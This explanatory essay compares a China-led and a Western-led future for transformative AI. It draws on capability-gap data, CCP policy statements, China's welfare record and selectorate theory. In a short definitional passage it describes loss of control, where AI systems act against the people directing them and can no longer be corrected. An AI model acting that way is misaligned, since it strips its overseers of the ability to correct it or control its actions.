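# Would AI led by China be better or worse for humanity than AI led by the West?

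## The question and what it compares

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence, and many American politicians and company heads say the two countries are in a race. The debate over who should win is mostly about transformative AI, which would change the economy and the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. People who want the United States to win usually assume that American transformative AI would be better for the world than Chinese transformative AI. In April 2025, a user of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and reasoning, asked for the argument behind this assumption.

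In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), Tomás B. questioned the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be better in the hands of the US government than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China. AGI is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. He thought this assumption was treated as an axiom by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. For the sake of argument, he accepted the view he attributed to them that AGI will serve the national interest of a great power, but he asked, "Has anyone written a justification for this assumption?" He is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what his life would be like under each.

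It makes sense to judge this from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, since nearly four in five people live outside both China and the United States. "Better for humanity" has to mean that people's lives go better, in their health, prosperity, freedom, relationships and sense of meaning. Theories differ on how much each of these counts, and some of the disagreement about China and the United States comes from that difference.

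Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used the threat to argue against regulation, and defence contractors used it to argue for bigger military budgets. Some of the people who made the case stood to gain from it, though Transformer grants that others believe it sincerely. Their conclusion may still be true, but this history helps explain how it spread so widely with so little argument to support it.

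An older slogan holds that if we don't build AGI, China will, and that would be worse. DMMF, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted the first claim, pointing to China's trouble obtaining advanced chips and to the threat that powerful AI might pose to the party's ideology. Chinese companies have since come within months of the American ones, so it is hard to maintain that they lack the ability. It is less clear what they would do if Western laboratories stopped. The Korea Times (2026), in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, reported that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came this way. To the extent that they did rely on distillation, an American halt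 would slow them too.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Transformative AI need not be that capable. Millions of cheap systems that did most office and laboratory work as well as people do might be enough to transform an economy.

Alignment means getting an AI to do what its makers intend, whether or not that intention is good. An AI perfectly aligned with a torturer would help him torture. When alignment fails badly enough, the result is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of everyone responsible for directing them and nobody can correct them any longer. Tomás B.'s question sets this possibility aside by supposing that the AI does serve some country's national interest, though he was pessimistic about whether it would.

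A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chose to. According to Transformer, this idea became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, along with the ideas that AGI was close and that it would arrive suddenly. The three support one another. If AGI arrives suddenly and can then speed up the building of better AI, a small head start might grow into a very large one before anyone catches up. If progress is gradual, the same head start may mean little more than launching products earlier.

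### Who would be leading

"China-led" and "Western-led" can each refer to a government, a company under that government's jurisdiction, or a coalition of states, and these do not always coincide. Anthropic is a private company, yet Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes the Trump administration debating how best to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, in 2019 and that the company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. If Z.ai had the best model in the world, China would lead in one sense, but it would still be unclear how far the CCP directed what the model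 did. Both the company and the party are also distinct from the Chinese people.

The coalition sense appears in a 2024 essay by Amodei, who proposed an "entente" in which allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. The allies would offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. States that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military.

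At present, such a coalition would have only one member with frontier models, the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that developers in the United States made every model at the frontier since 2023. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because Epoch lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom, but its parent company is American. Continental Europe is well behind. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135 on the index. A model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released eight days earlier scored 139, and Anthropic's best model from that month scored 143. Allies have some leverage because they hold parts of the supply chain, most importantly the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. But if the current situation continues, a "Western-led"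 future would mean that American companies build the AI and the American government has the most say over them.

### Three comparisons

One reply to Tomás B. pointed out that people rarely face a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. The choice is more likely to be between AGI in the United States alone and AGI in both countries. More likely still, it is about timing, such as whether China reaches AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after.

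Each comparison depends on different facts. Most people have in mind China leading instead of the United States, and that is the comparison that requires a judgement about the two systems of government. If both countries have the technology, the character of each still matters, but so does the relationship between them. They may restrain each other, and neither may be able to dictate to the rest of the world. They may also cut corners to keep up with each other, or fight. If only the timing differs, the answer depends almost entirely on what the leader could do with the extra months.

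Arguments often slide from one of these to another. Someone shows that a world run from Beijing would be worse than one run from Washington, and concludes that the United States should accept large costs to gain three months. A little arithmetic shows the missing step. Write V(US) and V(China) for how well things would go under each country's lead, and suppose that a policy lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by some amount p, at a cost K in other respects, such as extra haste or hostility. The policy is worth having only if

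p × (V(US) − V(China)) > K.

A person can be quite certain that the bracket is positive and still reject the policy because p is tiny or K is large. Someone who sees only a modest difference between the two governments might support a measure that has a small K and shifts the odds a lot.

The timing comparison is the closest to actual policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over the CCP, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is that a bigger lead is always better, which would mean the time to slow down never comes.

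Whichever comparison is meant, the answer depends on four things: whether the leader keeps control of its AI, how much power the lead gives it, what it does with that power, and whether anyone can change course later. These factors interact. A government that loses control of its AI cannot carry out its plans, good or bad. A bad leader can do less harm if its lead gives it little power, and a bad decision is much less serious if later generations can reverse it. The replies to Tomás B. addressed all four factors. One commenter wanted to know whether a country's laboratories could produce an aligned superintelligence at all before asking what its rulers would do with one. Others said American courts, newspapers and elections could help correct mistakes, and another expected the Chinese government to share the wealth more evenly.

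### The gap in late 2026

Which country leads in AI depends on what is being compared. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, divides the contest into computing power, models and applications. It estimated that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, which it equated to a lead of one or two years, and thought China was most likely to win on applications such as factories, robots and drones. That ratio is older than the figures below and depends heavily on chip smuggling and export rules. Others also compare electricity, talent and data. Qian argues that none of these would shift the frontier much during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of the advanced chips it would need to use the surplus for AI.

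Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and similar in cyber skills to an Anthropic model only four months older. CAISI is part of the US government, so it has a stake in the comparison, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results on cyber tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the same two Chinese models match American-style closed models (ones whose parameters the developer keeps private) from four to seven months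 earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The newest figures suggest that the gap between American and Chinese models has widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November 2026 the top American model scored 65 on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while the top Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. It also cited an Epoch estimate that two slightly older models were six to seven months apart, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia and stronger defences against distillation. The nine months are a projection, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that counted against Chinese models, so part of the 18-point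 difference may come from that change.

Some analysts see near parity instead. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the top models at 2.7%. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. But only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese. A small gap on a test is also weak evidence of parity when every strong model scores near the top of the scale. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. CAISI also tested the models on rewriting software in a new programming language, using private problems that no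 developer could have trained on. There GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with margins of error of about four points each.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had even more uneven results. Within weeks, it was nearly level with the leading American models on one measure and far behind them on another. In July 2026 it ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, though The Korea Times noted that it had slipped to ninth by September as new American models came out. Also in July, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a joint British and American assessment in which it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models.

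Even the conversion into months depends on the method. New models arrive in jumps, and scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer changes according to whether one matches the trailing model to the next model above it, the next one below, or a smooth trend line. For example, Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download, including most of the leading Chinese ones) have trailed closed models by 8 points on the index, which it counts as four months. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months.

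All these comparisons use models available to the public or a testing body. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of Z.ai's next release, guesses that Z.ai publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic wait for months. If that is right, the American companies have better models in-house than any ranking shows, and the true gap is wider than measured.

A Chinese lead in frontier models would therefore require a change such as a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking, a long American pause or a large theft of American technology. The present American lead of 8 index points is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a noticeable product improvement but hardly enough to let one country rule others. Astral Codex Ten points out that the lead would matter far more if American models reached superintelligence while Chinese ones were still approaching it, and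 that China's strength in robots and drones would then look less impressive.

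## The case that a government with good stated goals would be acceptable

Suppose China did reach superintelligence first and kept control of it. There is a fairly simple argument that most people would still live well:

1. China's leaders say they want AI to improve people's lives.
2. What leaders say is some evidence of what they want.
3. Superintelligence would make it very cheap to give everyone a good life, so even a weak wish to do so would be enough.
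4. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow has less reason to repress people.
5. So most people would probably live well.

The argument is meant to show only that a Chinese lead would be acceptable, not that it would be as good as an American one. If the argument is sound, the difference between the two is smaller than most people in Washington assume, and avoiding a Chinese lead justifies less sacrifice than they think. The same argument applies to other governments. Donald Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI also names human flourishing as a purpose of American dominance, and anyone who believes one government's stated goals should explain why they doubt the other's.

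### What Chinese leaders say they want

China's government called for a "people-centered approach" to AI in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Its stated goal was "increasing the wellbeing of humanity", on condition that AI keeps society secure and respects people's rights and interests. The initiative also listed humanity's common values as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described AI as an international public good. Another translation of that plan, China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed serving the people and respecting sovereignty first among its principles.

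Both of these address the rest of the world. The main domestic policy is AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through nearly every industry and part of society by 2035. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced it in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). One of its six areas is people's well-being, which covers jobs, teaching, medical diagnosis, and care for elderly and disabled people. Another is governance, which includes public safety and law enforcement. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), the plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without improving anyone's life, because they measure adoption.

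Xi Jinping has said similar things. He told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). In July 2026, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI should bring "shared prosperity and common security" and always stay under human control (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). His slogan for sharing wealth within China is "common prosperity". In a 2021 article in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, he explained that this meant prosperity for everyone rather than a few, though not equal incomes.

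Other statements put the party's hold on power first. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security and top intelligence official, wrote about AI in a magazine published by the country's internet regulator. In the first part, which David Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen went through Xi's teachings on AI. He wrote that AI policy must consider the well-being of all humanity, and that the ultimate goal of innovation should be to satisfy people's hopes for a better life.

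He then listed six risks, and the first was to "political security". He feared that hostile forces would use AI to produce political rumours and stir up conflict at low cost. "This poses a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security," he wrote, as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The other five were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. The Chinese text, which the finance site 金融界 carried as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), gives biased algorithms and misuse of personal data as examples of the strain on governance. The six risks do not include mass unemployment or misuse of AI by the state itself.

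Chen's remedies included party control of the internet and data, according to Vesti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site relaying a Newsweek report. The same report quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who read the article as evidence that the party sees itself in a race with the United States to control AI, data, information and ultimately the future of society.

Gao may be right, but Chen is responsible for security, and a Chinese health minister would presumably have started with hospitals, so the order of Chen's list is weak evidence of how the whole leadership ranks its aims. Xi's 2014 statement to the first meeting of China's National Security Commission is better evidence. He said that people's security is the purpose of national security and political security is its foundation, a doctrine Chen's article also invokes. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (June 2026), an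 article in the party's main newspaper, People's Daily, quoted Xi on the need to protect "the people's interests and national security" together.

In party theory, the party's rule and people's welfare don't conflict, because the party's rule makes that welfare possible. A leader can sincerely believe this and want both. But in practice the two can conflict. An AI adviser that helped workers organise for higher pay, or told villagers which officials had stolen from them, would probably improve their lives while weakening the party's control. None of the statements about well-being indicates that the party would give up any control in such a case, and Chen's remedies suggest that it would not.

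### When a statement is evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. For example, a driver who signals a left turn has no reason to lie. But a government that wants the world to trust its AI would profess good intentions whether or not it had them.

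The amount a statement should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely a well-meaning ruler is to make it than an indifferent one. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that China's leaders truly want to raise human welfare. If well-meaning leaders would always promise to do so, and indifferent leaders would promise it nine times out of ten, then hearing the promise should raise their confidence to

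1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

So premise 2 is true, but the statement is very weak evidence of good intentions. A sacrifice is stronger evidence because an indifferent leader would usually be unwilling to make it. If 60% of well-meaning leaders would make a particular sacrifice and only 10% of indifferent ones would, seeing a leader make it should raise the same person's confidence that the leader means well from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

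Most of what China has offered the world on AI is closer to the first kind. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and said that China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. Both are useful, and the warnings may save lives. But 1,000 places a year is very little for a country whose core AI industries Xi valued at one trillion yuan or more, and the offer wins goodwill, so an indifferent government would probably make it too. The 2023 initiative also gives no one outside China a way to enforce its principles. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be far more convincing, as would a legal right to a share of AI profits that courts could uphold against the party.

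Repeating a promise at home for years can make it harder to break, since people come to expect the result and may blame leaders who fail to deliver it. China's promise of "common prosperity" might work this way. But the government also controls the press where people would voice that blame, so its leaders risk less if they fail.

### The record on poverty and welfare

Past conduct is better evidence than speeches, and part of China's record is extraordinary. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre estimated in 2022 that the number of Chinese people living on less than $1.90 a day had fallen by close to 800 million over 40 years, almost three-quarters of the worldwide reduction.

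It is harder to tell how much this reveals about what the party wants. Much of the gain came from growth after 1978, when the party allowed farmers to sell their surplus and businesses to compete. Two decades earlier, the party had also professed concern for ordinary people, but its Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions. The party's policies changed far more between the two periods than its stated goal did.

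The campaign against rural poverty that ended in 2020 is better evidence of intentions. In February 2021, Xi said it had cost nearly 1.6 trillion yuan over eight years and lifted the last 98.99 million rural poor above China's national poverty line. Poor villagers have little political power, so a government that cared only about powerful people might not have bothered. But the campaign also earned the party a great deal of prestige, which an indifferent government would want too, so the spending is weaker evidence of good intentions than its size suggests.

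China's record on redistribution is less encouraging. In 2025 the central government raised the minimum basic pension for rural residents and city-dwellers without workplace pensions to 143 yuan a month, or about $20. Local governments add to it, but the total is still small for a country with China's industrial capacity. This is partly deliberate. In the same Qiushi article on common prosperity, Xi warned against "welfarism" that would support lazy people, and said China should avoid excessive guarantees even when it became richer.

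That last point goes against premise 3, which assumes that a richer government would be more generous because generosity would cost it less. How much it weakens the premise depends on why Xi objects to welfare. If he fears that people will stop working and the economy will suffer, he loses that reason once machines do the work. If he thinks hardship is good for people, he may keep objecting however rich the government becomes. In the replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter suspected the latter, citing Xi's dislike of "decadent" entertainment and his advice to the young to "eat bitterness". The commenter also noted that in downturns Xi prefers investing in strategic industries to giving households money, but thought he sincerely believed in parts of the socialist dream, including dignity and better lives for ordinary people.

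The United States also has a weak record on redistribution. Another commenter in that discussion expected American AI to enrich billionaires and leave everyone else with a basic income at best, because the very rich had taken most of the gains from productivity over the last 50 years. Someone replied that American voters could demand something else if AI took their jobs, and that this pressure might quickly change the country's ideology. This reply relies on voters being able to force the government to share the gains, rather than on the government wanting to.

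China's treatment of minorities is the worst part of its record. From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang, in the far west, detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps and placed the region under intense surveillance. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. China's government says the camps were vocational training centres and part of a campaign against terrorism.

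Someone who adds up welfare might reply that minorities are a small share of China's population and would be a tiny share of a much larger future population. The argument's conclusion is about most people, who could live well while a minority suffered terribly. But Xinjiang also matters because the party held nearly complete power there over people whose support it did not need and whose way of life it wanted to change. If AI gave China a decisive strategic advantage, far more people would be in that position, including most people outside China.

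### Political meritocracy

Some philosophers also argue that the party can be trusted with large decisions because it chooses its leaders well. Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for many years, made this case in *The China Model* (2015). Chinese officials usually pass competitive exams and then spend decades running counties, cities and provinces before they can reach the top, while an American president may have no experience in government. Bell argues that selecting leaders for ability and virtue can produce better long-term policy than elections do, although he wants democracy at the local level. He also warns that such a system risks corruption, a ruling group that closes itself off, and difficulty persuading people outside that group that its rule is legitimate.

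Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, developed a related view in *Against Political Equality* (2019). He complains that voters choose leaders who serve voters, so foreigners and future generations count for little even when a decision affects them enormously, as decisions about AI may. He proposes combining an elected house of parliament with another whose members earn their seats by merit, and he also wants the rule of law and basic liberties. He is therefore defending an ideal that China's present system does not meet, and critics could use his argument against Beijing as easily as against Washington.

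The evidence conflicts on whether the party promotes people for good results. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion when their provinces grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found that growth did not help members of the party's Central Committee rise in rank, but that ties to top leaders, education and success in collecting revenue did. The two studies cover different levels of the hierarchy, so both may be right. Results could matter for running a province, and connections for joining the people at the very top who would decide how to use superintelligence.

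Tomás B. suggested that the Chinese governing class was more intelligent than the American one and that this might count in its favour. A commenter answered that intelligence is a good sign only in someone who cares about you. Competence makes a government better at getting what it wants, so even a perfect system for choosing able leaders would help only if premise 2 holds, and would make things worse if it doesn't.

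### How cheap a good life could become

The third premise matters most, because it allows the argument to succeed even if China's leaders care about other people only a little. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the governance researchers Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, develops the underlying idea by distinguishing goals that limited resources can satisfy from goals that always benefit from more. Feeding everyone on Earth is a goal of the first kind, because once everybody has enough good food, more resources add very little. An example of the second kind is filling as much of the universe as possible with one's own monuments. A rich enough world could meet a great many limited goals at once and still have nearly all its resources left over.

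The world economy produces somewhat more than $110 trillion a year. If output grew 1,000-fold and a ruler kept 99% of it, the 1% set aside for everyone else would be ten times today's output. Divided equally among the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, it would come to more than $130,000 each per year.

If output grows by a factor of G and the ruler gives away a share s, people receive s × G times what the whole world produces now. At 1,000-fold growth, a 0.1% share matches what the world produces today. At tenfold growth, still a huge change, a 1% share gives people only a tenth of that, and they would depend on whatever else they could earn. Reaching 1,000-fold growth takes about 234 years at 3% a year and about 26 years at 30%. The argument is therefore much stronger for superintelligence than for milder kinds of transformative AI.

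The larger problem is that s could be zero. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn recommended that policymakers aim for a world in which many people's goals are met, but their argument is not a prediction that a ruler with the power to do this would choose it. The low cost of helping foreigners removes one reason to refuse, but a ruler who doesn't care about them at all, or wants them to stay poor and dependent, has no more reason to pay them than before.

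Some goals also have no upper limit, and military security is the most worrying of these. If China faced an American rival that was growing just as quickly, its leaders might put every extra unit of output into weapons and computing power, because an arms race depends on having more than the other side. Even 1% might seem like too much to give away. The abundance argument is therefore more convincing when one country has already won than when both are still competing, but a country that has won also faces nobody who can hold it to its promises.

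With superintelligence, a government that wanted to watch everyone, or to punish the families of dissidents, could also do so with a tiny fraction of its resources. If a slight preference for people's welfare is enough to make them rich, a slight preference for controlling them may be enough to take away their privacy. The argument works only if China's leaders have weakly good preferences and very few bad ones.

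### Whether a secure ruler would repress less

The fourth premise is meant to address the bad preferences. Much repression comes from a government's fear that criticism will grow into a protest movement that could bring it down. If superintelligence made it impossible to overthrow the party, and everyone knew it, an angry article would no longer be a threat. Tiny drones could stop the few people who tried to use violence, so the police would not need to watch what everyone else said. People would still be unable to rebel, but they might be able to speak, worship and protest more freely than Chinese citizens can today.

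Research on repression gives this some support. In a 2007 review of the field, the political scientist Christian Davenport found that governments nearly always respond to challenges to their rule with more repression. Fewer challenges would therefore probably mean less repression.

But people who find this argument plausible tend to have limited confidence in it, and history gives them good reason for doubt. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because their power was secure. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he began the Great Terror, in which the Soviet state executed about 700,000 people in two years. Xi faces no visible challenger and removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, yet lawyers, journalists and academics in China have become less free under him. The party has governed for more than 75 years, and Chen still put rumours at the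 top of his list.

One answer is that none of these rulers was secure in the required sense. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. A ruler whose army and police consisted of obedient AI systems might be safe from his own generals for the first time in history, and perhaps he would then relax. Nobody can test this in advance. Relying on AI forces would also remove the generals' power to restrain him, and a ruler who needs nobody's support could have incentives to act against everyone else's interests.

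Governments also repress people for reasons other than fear. Chinese authorities have limited children's hours of video games because they think the games are bad for them, and have pressed Uyghurs and Tibetans to adopt the national language and culture because they want a more unified nation. A ruler with such aims would still have them once he was secure, and could pursue them with less effort and less resistance. AI would therefore affect repression in two ways, by reducing the need for it and by making it easier. The reduced need might matter more for a ruler motivated mostly by fear, but the greater ease would probably matter more for one who wants to improve or unify his people whether they like it or not.

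How a government becomes secure also matters. While people could still overthrow the party, its leaders would be building the means to prevent it, and that period might be more repressive than the present. Afterward, the monitoring systems would be cheap to keep running, and officials whose careers depended on them would have reasons to argue that the danger had not passed.

### If freedom is part of living well

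So far the argument has treated a good life mainly as a matter of health, comfort and safety. On that view, freedom matters because people are unhappy without it, and a sufficiently rich and tolerant one-party state might make almost everyone happy. But many people think freedom is part of a good life in itself. The party can't easily call this a foreign standard, because China's 2023 initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values. The party does use the words differently. Its "whole-process people's democracy" includes consultation and elections to local congresses, but no way to vote the party out.

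Even if premise 4 is correct and a secure party lets people say what they like, their speech could not change who governs them, and they would be free to speak only for as long as the party allowed. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that this is not freedom. A slave with a kind master may never receive an unwelcome order, but he remains a slave, because the master could give one at any time and nobody could stop him. On Pettit's view, even the most tolerant ruler dominates his subjects if they cannot remove or restrain him.

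How much this counts against the argument depends on how the parts of a good life combine. If they add up, then enough health and wealth can make up for a loss of freedom, and billions of people who are poor today might gladly accept the exchange. But if a good life requires a minimum of each part, no income can make up for too little freedom. Most people's views are probably somewhere in between. A farmer without clean water and a journalist in prison would probably give different answers without either being wrong about the facts.

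It is difficult to find out what Chinese people think of the bargain they have now. In a long-running survey by researchers at Harvard University, 95.5% of Chinese respondents in 2016 were satisfied with the central government. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) suspected that people were afraid to answer such questions honestly. They used list experiments, in which each person reports only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they agreed with the sensitive one. Support for the party was above 90% when they asked directly and between 50% and 70% with the lists. Even the lower range would please many elected governments. But the respondents had grown up with censored news, and it is hard to know what they would think after hearing the party's critics for a few years.

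Abundance makes freedom more important to the comparison. An extra $10,000 a year matters much less to a rich person than to a poor one. If either country's AI could make everyone rich, material welfare would give people little reason to prefer one leader to the other, and most of the remaining difference would lie in how free they were and how much say they had over their society. So even if premise 3 is true, it doesn't show that it hardly matters who leads, because the Chinese system starts well behind the American one on both, provided that the United States keeps the freedoms it has.

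## Why authoritarian incentives may defeat stated goals

China's leaders may sincerely want AI to give everyone a good life. But a ruler who loses power can't carry out his plans, so he first has to do whatever keeps him in office. If that means enriching a few powerful people and frightening everyone else, the public may benefit little from his good intentions. Many political scientists therefore try to predict what a government will do by looking at who could remove it, more than at what its leaders say they want.

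### Whom a ruler has to please

The best-known theory of this kind is selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is roughly half of those who vote, or fewer under some electoral rules. For a one-party state, lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give party members as the selectorate and the central committee as the winning coalition. In China, that would mean about 100 million party members and about 200 full members of the committee. The people whose support Xi needs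 may be a somewhat different group, with more generals and security chiefs, but they are still a tiny share of China's 1.4 billion people.

The leader can spend his budget on private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as government contracts or permission to take bribes, go only to the people he chooses. Public goods, such as honest courts or clean air, benefit everyone. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend.

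Suppose the ruler of a country of 100 million people has $100 billion to spend. Spending it all on hospitals and clean water would give each resident benefits worth $3,000. If the ruler needs the support of only 1,000 people, he can give each of them $100 million instead. If he built the hospitals anyway, a rival could win those supporters over by promising to pay them. If he needs 50 million supporters, sharing out the money would give each of them only $2,000. They would rather have the hospitals and clean water, so even an equally selfish ruler would fund them.

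If each dollar of public spending creates m dollars of benefits, spread evenly over N people, then a coalition of W people prefers public goods when

W > N / m.

In the example m is 3, so hospitals become the ruler's best choice only if he depends on more than about 33 million people. The size of the budget cancels out of this formula, so becoming 1,000 times richer gives him no new reason to build hospitals, unless his supporters become so rich that they hardly care about more money. Cheaper public goods would lower the threshold. If AI made each dollar of health spending worth $1,000 in benefits, a coalition of just over 100,000 would be large enough, but a coalition of 1,000 would still prefer cash.

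The theory also explains why supporters in a dictatorship don't demand more. A rival who took over would pick his own coalition, and in the model each supporter's chance of a place in it is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the ruler needs 1,000 people and could choose them from a million, anyone who betrays him has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the next coalition. Supporters therefore stay loyal even if he pays them only a small part of what he has. In a democracy, the chance is closer to one in two, so leaders have to do more to keep their supporters. A small coalition chosen from a huge party suits a ruler best, because he can buy loyalty cheaply and keep a great deal to use as he likes.

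China fits this description of a ruler's ideal system, and the theory predicts that a coalition that small will produce a corrupt government with terrible public services. China does have plenty of corruption, but its public services are better than predicted. It has built the world's largest high-speed rail network and extended basic health insurance to nearly everyone, and its people now live about as long as Americans do. The statistical evidence for the theory is also disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) found a flaw in how the theory's original tests handled other variables. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted this but argued that the size of the winning coalition still predicts how many public goods a government provides.

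One plausible explanation for China's record is that its leaders depend on many people who have no say in choosing them. Workers produce the wealth that the state taxes. Soldiers and police carry out its orders, and large enough protests could bring it down. The leaders therefore have reasons to keep hundreds of millions of people healthy, educated and fairly content. This dependence partly substitutes for elections, so it would matter a great deal if AI ended it.

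Foreigners are outside both countries' coalitions. As Bai complained, elections give leaders little reason to serve people who can't vote for them. Selectorate theory therefore predicts that the two governments will differ greatly in how they treat the people they govern, but much less in how they treat people elsewhere who are affected by whichever country leads.

### The dictator's dilemma

A ruler who wants to serve the public has to find out what people want. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression makes this very difficult. People who fear a ruler praise him whether or not they support him, so he can't tell who is loyal. The more he threatens them, the less he knows what they think, and the more reason he has to fear them. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. He also pointed out that a dictator's subjects, unlike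 voters, have no easy way to punish a leader who breaks his promises.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled. He apparently expected applause, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

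Their mathematical version of the dilemma shows that Wintrobe's conclusion holds only some of the time. Suppose the ruler is popular with probability p. A popular ruler always sees signs of support, such as cheering crowds. An unpopular ruler sees them with probability q, which rises with repression because people are afraid not to cheer. After seeing a cheering crowd, the ruler and his opponents should both believe he is popular with probability

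p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If p is 30%, the cheering raises that probability to 81% in a mildly repressive country where q is 10%. In a harsh one where q is 90%, the probability rises only to 32%, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

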